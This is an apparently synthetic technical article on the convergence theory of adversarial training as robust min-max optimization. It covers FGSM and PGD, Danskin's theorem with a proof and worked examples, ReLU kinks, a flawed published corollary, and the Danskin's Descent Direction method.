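# Convergence theory of adversarial training as approximate robust min-max optimization

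## The robust training problem and the two loops that approximate it

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to give the same answer when an input is changed slightly and deliberately. The network is a function f_θ that turns an input, such as an image, into a probability for each class, where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Networks that do well on ordinary data can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, and one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. When they trained the same kind of network on both altered and clean digits, the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%.

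So adversarial training helps. It is harder to determine what it converges to, and under which conditions, than for ordinary training, because the quantity to minimize is itself a maximum.

### The objective

Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be n training points, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ. The loss ℓ(f_θ(x), y) is near zero when the network gives the label y a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Around each training point lies a set B(xᵢ) of allowed inputs, most often all inputs whose coordinates each stay within a radius r of those of xᵢ. Geometrically this set is a box. The training problem is then:

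minimize over θ the function φ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ) : x′ in B(xᵢ) }

The robust loss φ is the average, over the training points, of the loss at each point's worst allowed input. The inner maximization searches for these inputs with θ held fixed, and the outer minimization changes θ to lower φ. When r = 0, each allowed set contains only one input, so the maximum disappears and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

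Instead of the average in the formula above, many papers write an expectation over the whole data distribution. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) writes out how this expectation becomes the average for a finite training set. A bound on the average covers only the training points. Generalization theory deals with how a network behaves around new inputs.

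Researchers usually date the min-max formulation to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues split it into the inner and outer problems and trained networks on it with a strong attack. They trace problems of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose papers on the subject began in 1939. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, had already written the same objective for neural networks, together with a loop that alternates attacks and parameter updates. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, still describe the 2017 version as the de facto standard.

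### One round of training

A round begins with the current parameters and a batch of training points. An attack, written A, searches the allowed set of each point for an input with high loss and returns x̂ᵢ = A(θ, xᵢ). The parameters do not move during this search. The training program then treats the inputs it has found as ordinary data, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ, and steps against it. If the batch is the whole training set, the update is:

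θ_new = θ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇_θ ℓ(f_θ(x̂ᵢ), yᵢ)

The step size η > 0 is also called the learning rate. Each x̂ᵢ depends on θ, because a network with different parameters would be vulnerable to different inputs. The update nevertheless holds x̂ᵢ fixed; Danskin's theorem, covered in the next section, gives conditions under which this is valid. The next round discards the old x̂ᵢ and attacks the updated network to find new ones.

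The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss near x by its tangent plane and maximized that instead. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of the gradient pick out the corner. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x̂ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x), y))

FGSM returns the exact worst input for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. For a deep network, it is only as accurate as the tangent plane's approximation of the loss at distance r.

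Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

Here α is the attack's step size, separate from η. The projection Π moves any point outside B(x) to the nearest point inside, which for a box means clipping each coordinate. The steps follow the loss uphill, and "descent" in the method's name refers to descent on the negative of the loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 inside a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, starting from a random point in the box. Seven steps are enough to get from the centre of the box to its edge, but they may not reach the maximum loss.

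Every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the inner loop accounts for most of the computation. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, training the same network on CIFAR-10 took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with FGSM. Practitioners therefore cap the number of steps, and Liang and colleagues observe that they generally stop the attack early rather than try to solve the inner problem to optimality. A theory that assumes exact maximizers thus describes a procedure that is rarely used in practice.

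### Attack loss and robust loss

The outer loop works with the loss at the inputs that the attack returned. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, give this quantity its own definition, under the name surrogate loss. Here it is the attack loss:

L_A(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(A(θ, xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Since the attack returns an allowed input, L_A(θ) can never exceed φ(θ). At each training point the shortfall is the attack gap, e, and it can be large. Take a single training point x = 0 with radius r = 1, and suppose that the loss is 0.1 at x, climbs to its maximum of 3.0 at x′ = 0.5, and drops to 0.02 at x′ = 1. The slope at x is positive, so:

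FGSM returns x̂ = 0 + 1 = 1, which gives an attack loss of 0.02, while the worst allowed input, x′ = 0.5, gives a robust loss of 3.0.

If the loss is cross-entropy, the network gives the right label a probability of 98% at the attack's input and 5% at the worst input. PGD with steps of 0.1 would reach the peak at 0.5 and expose the problem, but it would miss a higher peak on the other side of x.

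Real networks do end up in this state. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM inputs and measured 90.9% accuracy under FGSM, higher than its 87.4% on clean images. Under seven steps of PGD, its accuracy was 0.0%. This collapse is usually called catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the loss in such a network, trained at a fixed radius of 8/255. When they varied the length of the FGSM step, accuracy fell sharply at some lengths, such as 2/255, and stayed high at others, such as 6/255. This roughly matches the toy example, with low loss where the training attack lands and high loss on the way there.

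The collapse does not happen in every run. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the model trained with FGSM had 43.0% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. But they also averaged the weights, softened the labels, and kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images. Choosing the checkpoint this way would hide a collapse late in training.

### What a verifier returns

A formal verifier takes a network and a specification, such as "every image within radius r of this one gets the label 7", and tries to determine whether the specification holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible outcomes: the tool proves the specification, reports a counterexample (an allowed input at which the network violates the specification), or runs out of time and leaves the answer unknown. The competition gave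 10 points for correctly proving or refuting the specification, 0 for a timeout and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) treats verification as an optimization problem. It scores the network's output with a satisfaction function, which is non-negative exactly when the output meets the specification. For the image above, this function could be the score of the label 7 minus the highest score of any other label, if a tie counts as a pass. The verifier looks for the minimum of the satisfaction function over the allowed inputs, and the specification holds if and only if that minimum is non-negative.

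An attack searches the same set but may miss a counterexample that exists. Boetius and colleagues call such searches falsifiers and include PGD among them. A counterexample found by an attack is as valid as one found by a verifier, since anyone can confirm it by running the network. If the attack finds none, one may still exist, whereas a verifier that finishes without finding one has proved that none exists. An attack gives a lower bound on the inner maximum of the loss, while many verification methods compute an upper bound.

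### The vocabulary of convergence proofs

Proofs about the outer loop start from standard facts about gradient descent on a function F(θ), which Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, collect. F has a Lipschitz gradient with constant β if moving θ by a distance d never changes the gradient by more than βd. In plain words, the slope cannot turn abruptly. It follows that one step of size η changes the function by a predictable amount:

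F(θ − η∇F(θ)) − F(θ) ≤ −η(1 − ηβ/2) ‖∇F(θ)‖²

Any step size below 2/β therefore lowers F wherever the gradient is nonzero. With η = 1/β, F decreases by at least ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2β).

A stationary point is a point where no small move improves F to first order. If θ is unconstrained, the gradient is zero there. Minima, saddle points and plateaus are all stationary. The inequality shows why gradient descent gets close to a stationary point. The total drop over T steps cannot exceed the gap between the starting value F(θ₀) and the lowest possible value, inf F, so at least one of the T points along the way satisfies ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2β(F(θ₀) − inf F)/T. The number of steps needed to bring the length of the gradient below a target accuracy ε is therefore proportional to 1/ε².

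Such a relation between steps and remaining error is a convergence rate. At this rate, halving ε quadruples the number of steps. If F is convex (bowl-shaped), the gap between F and its minimum shrinks like 1/T, so halving the gap doubles the number of steps. Under stronger conditions, the error shrinks by a constant factor at every step (linear convergence), so each halving takes only a fixed number of extra steps.

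These results do not automatically carry over to min-max problems. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) studied functions f(x, y) with a Lipschitz gradient, which one player minimizes over x and the other maximizes over y. The goal is to find a pair (x, y) at which neither player has a first-order improvement larger than ε. If f is concave in y, algorithms can find a suitable local solution with a number of evaluations polynomial in 1/ε and the dimension. Without concavity, they proved, every algorithm that can only query f and its gradient needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. The loss of a neural network is in general neither convex in its parameters nor concave in its input. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it does not show that adversarial training fails on any particular network, but it does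 rule out an efficient general guarantee of this kind from Lipschitz gradients alone. A convergence proof therefore needs further assumptions about the attack, the loss or the network, or must establish a different conclusion.

### Four things a proof can conclude

The weakest common convergence result is that the parameters approach a stationary point of the robust loss. This bounds the gradient of the loss but not the loss itself. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting one fixed class. A network whose hidden units all output zero ignores its input and can be at a stationary point. On ten equally common classes, its average loss is at least ln 10, about 2.3, and it misclassifies nine out of ten examples.

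A proof may instead show that the attack loss becomes small. For very wide networks, the main theorem of Gao and colleagues bounds the attack loss by the best robust loss available near the starting parameters, plus ε. How much a small attack loss reveals about robustness depends on the strength of the attack. Their definition even allows an attack that returns xᵢ unchanged, in which case the attack loss is the ordinary training loss.

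*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves a much stronger conclusion for wide networks, that the robust loss becomes small. Mądry and colleagues argue that a small loss at every allowed input guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds. This is right at a single training point. A network that misclassifies an input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy there is at least ln 2, about 0.69. But φ is an average over n points, so it must be below 0.69/n to rule out an error at all of them. For 50,000 training images, that is about 0.000014. With a robust loss of 0.01, around 700 images could still be misclassified under an allowed attack. An attack also only bounds φ from below, so no run of PGD can confirm that a given network has reached the value a theorem guarantees.

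The last possible conclusion is a verified network, meaning that a verifier has proved that the network, with its parameters fixed, meets the specification at every training point. A bound on the loss may not establish this, because the specification may require something that the training loss does not measure, such as a safety rule for an aircraft controller. A verified network can also have a sizeable robust loss, because verifying a classifier only requires showing that the correct label ranks first at every allowed input, and the network may give that label only a modest probability everywhere.

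## Danskin's theorem: the gradient of a worst-case loss

Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the training update computes the gradient of the robust loss, even though it holds the attacked inputs fixed.

The theorem comes from military planning. Danskin (1967) set it out in *The directional derivative*, a chapter of the monograph *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*. The book is about problems in which one side moves first and the other learns the move and counters it as well as possible. Its standard case is a mix of missile systems, such as Minuteman and Polaris, that is too large to hide from an opponent. In a 1966 paper, Danskin gave the example of defences built in concrete long before the battle, and noted that such problems called for "a new kind of derivative". Adversarial training has the same order of moves, with the parameters set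 first and the attack chosen in response.

### Statement

Take one training point (x, y) with allowed set B, and write g(θ, x′) = ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) for the loss at the input x′. The robust loss at this point is φ(θ) = max { g(θ, x′) : x′ in B }. Let M(θ) be the set of maximizers, that is, the allowed inputs at which g(θ, x′) = φ(θ). The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. B is nonempty and compact, which for a set of input vectors means closed and bounded.
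2. g is continuous in θ and x′ together.
3. For every x′ in B, g has a gradient with respect to θ, and this gradient is continuous in θ and x′ together.

Then φ has a one-sided derivative in every direction d:

φ′(θ; d) = lim [φ(θ + td) − φ(θ)] / t as t falls to 0 = max { ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x′), d⟩ : x′ in M(θ) }

Here ⟨·, ·⟩ is the dot product. The slope of the robust loss in a given direction is the largest slope of the ordinary loss in that direction across all worst-case inputs.

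The box of allowed inputs is compact, and a network with smooth activations meets the other two conditions. The loss need not be convex in θ or concave in x′. The version in Mądry and colleagues' appendix omits the second condition, continuity of the loss, which the theorem needs. For example, if the loss is x′ for x′ below 1 and 0 at x′ = 1, its gradient in θ is zero everywhere and therefore continuous, but the loss has no maximum on [0, 1]. The omission doesn't affect practical networks, which are continuous.

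The theorem also applies directly to the average over n training points. Liang and colleagues write the average of n separate maxima as a single maximum of the average over all combinations of n inputs. The two are equal because each input affects only its own term. The set of combinations is again compact, as the theorem requires.

A model with a single weight is enough to see the formula at work. Let it multiply its input by θ, and take the training point x = 1 with label 1, radius r = 0.5 and squared loss:

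g(θ, x′) = (θx′ − 1)², with x′ in [0.5, 1.5], and slope in θ equal to 2x′(θx′ − 1)

For θ ≠ 0, the loss is an upward parabola in x′, so the worst input is always an endpoint of the interval. At θ = 2, the endpoints have losses 0 and 4. The only maximizer is x′ = 1.5, and the theorem gives φ′(2) = 2 · 1.5 · (3 − 1) = 6. A finite difference gives nearly the same value, since φ(2.001) = 2.0015² ≈ 4.006002 and (4.006002 − 4)/0.001 ≈ 6.002.

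### Proof

The proof bounds the quotient q(t) = [φ(θ + td) − φ(θ)]/t from both sides as t > 0 shrinks to zero.

For the lower bound, pick any maximizer x* at θ and keep it while the parameters move. The network at θ + td may have an even worse input, so φ(θ + td) ≥ g(θ + td, x*), while φ(θ) = g(θ, x*) exactly. Therefore:

q(t) ≥ [g(θ + td, x*) − g(θ, x*)] / t, which tends to ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x*), d⟩

This holds for every maximizer, so no limit of q(t) can lie below the largest of these slopes.

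For the upper bound, take step lengths t₁, t₂, … that fall to zero and along which q approaches its highest limiting value. Let x_k be a maximizer at the moved parameters θ + t_k d. Now φ(θ + t_k d) = g(θ + t_k d, x_k) exactly, and φ(θ) ≥ g(θ, x_k). By the mean value theorem there is some s_k between 0 and t_k with:

q(t_k) ≤ [g(θ + t_k d, x_k) − g(θ, x_k)] / t_k = ⟨∇_θ g(θ + s_k d, x_k), d⟩

The inputs x_k may not converge, but B is compact, so some subsequence converges to a point x̄ in B. *First and Second-Order Directional Derivatives of a Max-Type Function* uses the same kind of subsequence to prove that the maximum is continuous. The limit x̄ is a maximizer at θ because every x′ in B satisfies g(θ + t_k d, x_k) ≥ g(θ + t_k d, x′), and so, by continuity, g(θ, x̄) ≥ g(θ, x′). Because the gradient is jointly continuous, the right-hand side of the earlier upper bound tends to ⟨∇_θ g(θ,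 x̄), d⟩ along this subsequence. This limit is at most the largest slope over M(θ), so the upper bound matches the lower bound.

Without compactness, the upper bound can fail. For example, an attacker might have infinitely many options, numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on, where option 0 has loss 0 and option n has loss θ − 1/n for n ≥ 1. At θ = 0, option 0 is the only maximizer, and its slope is 0. But for every θ > 0 the least upper bound of the losses is θ, so the worst-case loss rises with slope 1. The options that beat option 0 at θ > 0 are those numbered above 1/θ, so their numbers grow without bound as θ shrinks to 0, and they don't converge to any option.

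### One worst input

If x* is the only maximizer at θ, then φ′(θ; d) = ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x*), d⟩ in every direction d. Because this is linear in d and φ is locally Lipschitz (near any θ, its change is at most a constant times the distance moved), φ is differentiable at θ, with ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, x*). The training update computes exactly this vector when the attack finds x*.

It may look as if a term is missing. The worst input x*(θ) moves with θ, and the chain rule would give:

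dφ/dθ = ∂g/∂θ + ∂g/∂x′ · dx*/dθ

When x* lies in the interior of B, ∂g/∂x′ = 0 because x* is a maximum, so the extra term vanishes. In the example, x* is on the boundary at θ = 2, and ∂g/∂x′ = 2θ(θx′ − 1) = 8. But the worst input stays at 1.5 for all θ near 2, so dx*/dθ = 0 and the extra term still vanishes. The theorem also holds when x*(θ) has no derivative. A training program can therefore discard the steps the attack took to reach x* instead of differentiating through them.

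Economists call this result the envelope theorem. If a firm chooses its output x to maximize the profit px − c(x) at price p, its maximum profit rises at rate x as p increases, even though the firm adjusts x when the price changes. The formula holds even without compactness at any θ where φ and g(·, x*) both have gradients. The difference g(·, x*) − φ is never positive and equals zero at θ, so it has a maximum there. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the two gradients are equal.

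A locally Lipschitz function is differentiable at almost every point, so under Danskin's hypotheses the formula is exact for almost all θ. Training can still move θ directly toward a point where the worst-case loss is not differentiable.

### Tied worst inputs and the kink at the minimum

At θ = 1 in the example, both endpoints have loss 0.25. The slopes there are:

- at x′ = 0.5: 2 · 0.5 · (0.5 − 1) = −0.5
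- at x′ = 1.5: 2 · 1.5 · (1.5 − 1) = 1.5

As θ moves right from 1, the robust loss rises at rate max(−0.5, 1.5) = 1.5. Moving left reverses the signs, so the loss rises at rate max(0.5, −1.5) = 0.5. Because the loss rises in both directions, θ = 1 is a local minimum, and because φ is convex here, that minimum is global. The graph of φ has a corner there.

A tie between maximizing inputs produces a kink in φ only if their slopes with respect to θ differ. Suppose every hidden unit of a network outputs zero throughout the box, and still does after any small change of the parameters. All allowed inputs are then maximizers, but they have the same gradient, so φ is smooth. A kink also isn't always a minimum. At θ = 0 the example outputs zero for every input, so all x′ in [0.5, 1.5] tie at loss 1. Their slopes, −2x′, run from −3 to −1. The slope of φ jumps from −3 on the left to −1 on the right,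 so φ keeps decreasing as θ increases through 0.

Convexity in θ gives a second form of the theorem. A vector v is a subgradient of a convex function φ at θ if φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + ⟨v, θ′ − θ⟩ for every θ′, so that v is the slope of a plane that touches the graph from below. The subdifferential ∂φ(θ) is the set of all subgradients. If g is convex in θ for each x′, then φ is convex, and the gradient at any maximizer x* is a subgradient:

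φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, x*) ≥ g(θ, x*) + ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x*), θ′ − θ⟩ = φ(θ) + ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x*), θ′ − θ⟩

Weighted averages of subgradients are subgradients too. There are no others, because a subgradient v must satisfy ⟨v, d⟩ ≤ φ′(θ; d) for every d, and a vector outside the convex hull of the gradients would break this inequality in some direction. So:

∂φ(θ) = conv { ∇_θ g(θ, x′) : x′ in M(θ) }

where conv denotes the convex hull. In the example, ∂φ(1) is the interval [−0.5, 1.5]. It contains 0, which is the condition for a minimum of a convex function, and 0 is the average of the two slopes with weight 3/4 on x′ = 0.5 and 1/4 on x′ = 1.5.

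Bertsekas (1971), in *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty*, extended the formula to convex losses that are not differentiable. Whether a loss is convex may depend on how its parameters are written. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) applies the convex form to a Gaussian model under attack, but changes the parameters first because the negative log-likelihood is not convex in the mean and covariance matrix. No such change of parameters is available in general for a deep network.

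An attack returns one maximizer, so the training program steps along one of the slopes, never their average. As θ approaches the minimum at 1, the slope stays close to −0.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right. With a fixed step size of η = 0.1, gradient descent from θ = 1.02 moves to 0.861, 0.918, 0.972 and 1.023, then repeats the cycle. Without an attack (r = 0), the loss would be (θ − 1)², whose slope shrinks as θ approaches 1, and the same step size would remove a fifth of the remaining distance at each step.

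The descent inequality for functions with a Lipschitz gradient therefore does not apply to φ, whose gradient changes by 2 at a single point. Waiting for a small gradient also does not work as a stopping rule. Converging despite the kinks requires other tools, mainly shrinking steps and a smoothed measure of stationarity. The example also contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem, which states that any nonzero gradient at a maximizer yields a descent direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* refutes this corollary with its own counterexample.

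### When the attack misses the maximum

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, justify adversarial training by Danskin's theorem and then point out that it does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. The one-weight model shows what changes. Let the attack take one short gradient step from x = 1, without the sign function: x̂ = 1 + 0.05 · 2θ(θ − 1). At θ = 2 this gives x̂ = 1.2, and three different derivatives are in play:

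| Quantity at θ = 2 | Value |
|---|---|
| Slope used by the training update, with x̂ = 1.2 kept fixed | 3.36 |
| Derivative of the attack loss, including the movement of x̂ | 5.04 |
| Derivative of the robust loss | 6 |

The extra chain-rule term now adds 5.6 · 0.3 = 1.68, because x̂ is not a maximum and moves with θ. The slope used in the update differs from the slopes of both the attack loss and the robust loss, though all three have the same sign.

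An attack that stops at the wrong local maximum can also give a gradient with the wrong sign. At θ = 1.5, the loss is zero at x′ = 2/3 and rises on both sides, to 0.0625 at x′ = 0.5 and 1.5625 at x′ = 1.5. Gradient ascent from a random start ends at x′ = 0.5 one time in six. The slope in θ is −0.25 at that point but 3.75 at the true worst input, x′ = 1.5, so a descent step using the slope at x′ = 0.5 increases θ and raises the robust loss.

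Mądry and colleagues answer this objection by shrinking the allowed set. The point 0.5 is the true maximizer over [0.5, 2/3], so the theorem, applied to that interval, guarantees that a small step lowers the worst loss within it. This argument is correct, but the smaller set depends on where the attack stopped and may change in the next round. Lowering the worst loss on each subset therefore need not lower φ.

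Liang and colleagues give an example in which training stops. The loss is max(θx′, 0)², with x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, where the slope in θ is 2. The input x′ = 0 also satisfies the first-order condition for a maximum, but the slope there is zero, so training stops if the attack returns it. Squaring removes the kink of the ReLU, so the loss meets all of Danskin's hypotheses, and the zero slope arises only because the attack failed to find the worst input.

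### ReLU units and the generalized theorem

Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. A unit computes z from the weights and the input, so for given weights the jump happens along a surface in input space. If this surface crosses the allowed box, the third hypothesis may fail there. But the proof uses the gradient only near the maximizers, so a jump elsewhere in the box does not affect φ′(θ; d).

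Because the attack selects the inputs, training can meet the problematic points even if they have measure zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that measure zero keeps training from meeting them in practice, which would hold if the inputs were random. In *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, Pauwels (2021) discusses a function that can be written in the present notation as g(θ, x′) = −|θ − x′|. For every θ inside the allowed interval, the maximizer is x′ = θ, so the worst input is always on the kink. The maximum is 0 throughout the interval, so its true derivative is also 0. An attack that stops a millionth to one side of the kink has an attack gap of only a millionth, but it passes a slope of +1 or −1 to the training program.

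Landing exactly on the kink may not help either. If −|z| is written as z − 2·ReLU(z), software usually computes a slope of 1 at z = 0, because it sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. Gradient descent would then push θ steadily in one direction even though φ is flat.

Worst inputs can easily lie on kinks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the box splits into regions on each of which the class scores are linear in x′. Cross-entropy is convex in those scores, so the loss on each region reaches its maximum at one of the region's corners. Each of these corners is either a corner of the box or lies on a surface where some unit switches. So if no corner of the box is a worst input, every worst input at a region's corner lies on a switching surface. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss at PGD inputs fell consistently during training, which suggests that the computed gradients are usually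 good enough to lower the attack loss. Their experiments did not measure how often the true maximizer lies on a kink.

Extending the theorem to functions with kinks requires a generalized derivative that exists at the kinks. The Clarke subdifferential of a locally Lipschitz function at θ is the convex hull of the limits of its gradients at differentiable points approaching θ. For ReLU at zero, this is the interval [0, 1]. The idea goes back to Francis Clarke. His 1973 thesis already contained a rule for the maximum of a collection of continuously differentiable functions, according to *Generalized directional derivatives and subgradients of nonconvex functions* (Rockafellar, 1980).

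Liang and colleagues state a general version, which they trace to Clarke's paper of 1975. It keeps the compact set and replaces the smoothness of g by these conditions:

- g is upper semicontinuous in θ and x′ together, meaning that its value cannot jump down in the limit;
- g is locally Lipschitz in θ, with one constant that serves for all x′ in B;
- g has one-sided directional derivatives in θ and is Clarke regular in θ;
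- the subdifferential ∂_θ g(θ, x′) is upper semicontinuous in θ and x′ together, so that limits of subgradients at nearby points are still subgradients.

The conclusion has the same form as in the convex case, without requiring convexity:

∂φ(θ) = conv of the union of ∂_θ g(θ, x′) over all x′ in M(θ)

ReLU networks can violate the regularity condition. A function is Clarke regular at a point if its one-sided derivative in each direction equals the largest limiting slope in that direction among nearby points. Convex functions such as |z| and ReLU are regular, but −|z| is not regular at zero, because its derivative to the right is −1 while the slope just left of zero is +1. A network with negative weights after its ReLU units can contain such downward kinks. Pauwels notes that in general ∂φ(θ) is contained in the hull on the right-hand side of the formula but may not equal it. For −|θ − x′|,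 the formula gives [−1, 1], while the correct set is {0}.

Pauwels fixes this with a stricter formula, which includes a vector u only if (u, 0) belongs to the Clarke subdifferential of g, taken jointly in θ and x′, at a maximizer. On the kink of −|θ − x′|, this joint subdifferential consists of the pairs (s, −s) with s between −1 and 1. The second entry is zero only when s = 0, so the formula gives the correct derivative, 0. The formula is stated for unconstrained x′, but it can handle a box constraint if one evaluates g at the projection of x′ onto the box and subtracts the distance from x′ to the box.

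Pauwels proves that the convex hull of these vectors is a conservative gradient, meaning that integrating any selection from it along a path recovers the change in φ. The proof requires g to be definable. Any function whose graph can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities is definable, as are most objectives in applications. For a definable loss, the hull contains only ∇φ(θ) except on finitely many lower-dimensional surfaces. The formula can fail completely when g is not definable. Pauwels constructs a Lipschitz function whose maximum equals θ on [0, 1], but for which the formula allows the slope 0 at every θ, so gradient descent could get stuck at any point. This cannot happen for ReLU networks with the usual losses, because they are definable. But a standard training program only differentiates with respect to θ at the attack's input, and does not check that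 the matching entry for x′ is zero.

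## Tied worst-case inputs and steps that raise the robust loss

Mądry and colleagues argued that when several allowed inputs tie for the highest loss, a training step lowers the robust loss no matter which one the attack returns. Their argument contains an error, and the conclusion can fail even when the attack always finds a true maximum.

### The corollary and its proof

Their Corollary A.2 concerns a single training point. Let x* be any maximizer at θ, and let h = ∇_θ g(θ, x*) be the gradient there. If h is not zero, the corollary says, then −h is a descent direction, meaning that φ falls along it for small enough steps. The proof applies Danskin's formula in the direction h:

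φ′(θ; h) = max { ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x′), h⟩ : x′ in M(θ) } ≥ ⟨h, h⟩ = ‖h‖² > 0

The inequality is correct, because x* is one of the inputs in the maximum. But it only shows that φ rises along +h. Where φ is differentiable, reversing the direction reverses the sign of the slope, so φ falls along −h. At a kink the two slopes are separate numbers, and the formula needs a second application:

φ′(θ; −h) = −min { ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x′), h⟩ : x′ in M(θ) }

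Let h be the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input that the attack found. The slope of the robust loss along −h is the negative of the smallest dot product between h and the gradients at the tied inputs. The dot product at the found input is ‖h‖², but the others can be lower. The slope is negative exactly when every dot product is positive, and a single negative one is enough to make the robust loss rise. A small enough step along −h is guaranteed to lower the loss only at the input that the attack found.

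The slip is easy to miss, and *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) repeats it along with the corollary and proof. It reads "−d is a descent direction" as Φ′(x, d) > 0, but that inequality says that Φ increases along +d. The error does no harm there because the paper notes that its own problem doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The same one-line proof works when the inner problem is a minimum, as in a problem from *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies attacks that alter an input and a model together. The slope of a minimum in any direction is the smallest slope among the tied inputs, so along −h it is at most −‖h‖², regardless of the slopes at the other tied inputs.

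### A counterexample with two parameters

Cevher's *Mathematics of Data* (2023), a set of lecture slides for a course at EPFL, marks the corollary "proven wrong!" and gives a simple counterexample. Its loss is θx′ with x′ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. As in the one-weight model with its tie at θ = 1, the corollary fails at the minimum, here θ = 0, where no direction lowers the robust loss.

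With a single parameter, the corollary fails only if the slopes at the tied worst-case inputs include a positive one and one that is negative or zero, and θ is then already a stationary point. With two parameters, it can fail at a point where a descent direction exists.

Let the allowed set contain two inputs, a and b, with these losses near θ = (0, 0):

- loss at a: 1 + θ₁, with gradient (1, 0)
- loss at b: 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂, with gradient (−2, 1)

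Both losses are 1 at θ = (0, 0). If the attack returns a, the training program steps along (−1, 0). The loss at a falls at rate 1, but the loss at b changes at rate (−2)(−1) + 1 · 0 = +2, so after a step of size η the robust loss is 1 + 2η. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but doesn't remove it. If the attack returns b instead, the step goes along (2, −1), and the loss at b falls at rate 5 while the loss at a rises at rate 2. A gradient step on either input therefore raises the robust loss, even though θ = (0, 0) is not a minimum.

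### The shortest vector in the hull

To find a direction that lowers both losses, mix the two gradients. With weight λ on a and 1 − λ on b, the mixture is (3λ − 2, 1 − λ), and its squared length is 10λ² − 14λ + 5. This is smallest at λ = 0.7, which gives the vector v = (0.1, 0.3). Moving along −v changes the losses at these rates:

- at a: −(1 · 0.1 + 0 · 0.3) = −0.1
- at b: −(−2 · 0.1 + 1 · 0.3) = −0.1

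Both losses fall at rate 0.1, the squared length of v. The same construction works in general. Let v be the shortest vector in the convex hull of the tied gradients, and let u be any of those gradients. The segment from v to u lies in the hull, so it contains nothing shorter than v. Therefore ⟨v, u − v⟩ ≥ 0, which gives ⟨v, u⟩ ≥ ‖v‖², so every tied loss falls along −v at a rate of at least ‖v‖². If v = 0, no direction lowers φ to first order, and θ is a stationary point.

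The direction −v/‖v‖ is also the direction of steepest descent. For any direction d of length 1, the slope of φ is the largest of the tied slopes, so it is at least their weighted average ⟨v, d⟩, which is never below −‖v‖. Along −v/‖v‖, the slope is exactly −‖v‖. In the example, the robust loss falls by about 0.32 per unit of distance in this direction.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, by Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), turned the corrected reading of Danskin's theorem into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi computes many worst-case inputs instead of one and looks for the steepest descent direction given all of them.

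The set of tied inputs may be infinite, but DDi uses only a finite sample of it. Because the gradient is continuous, a missed maximizer close to a sampled one has a similar gradient. Suppose v is the shortest vector for the sample, and the gradient at a missed maximizer is within distance c of the gradient at a sampled one. Then the loss at the missed input changes along −v at a rate of at most −‖v‖² + c‖v‖, which is negative if c is smaller than ‖v‖. There is no such guarantee if the sample misses a whole cluster of maximizers. In the example, a sample containing only a gives the step along (−1, 0) again.

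Each additional maximizer requires another attack, so finding ten per image makes the attack phase, which already takes most of the computation, about ten times as long. The method also needs separate parameter gradients to combine, whereas ordinary training needs only their average.

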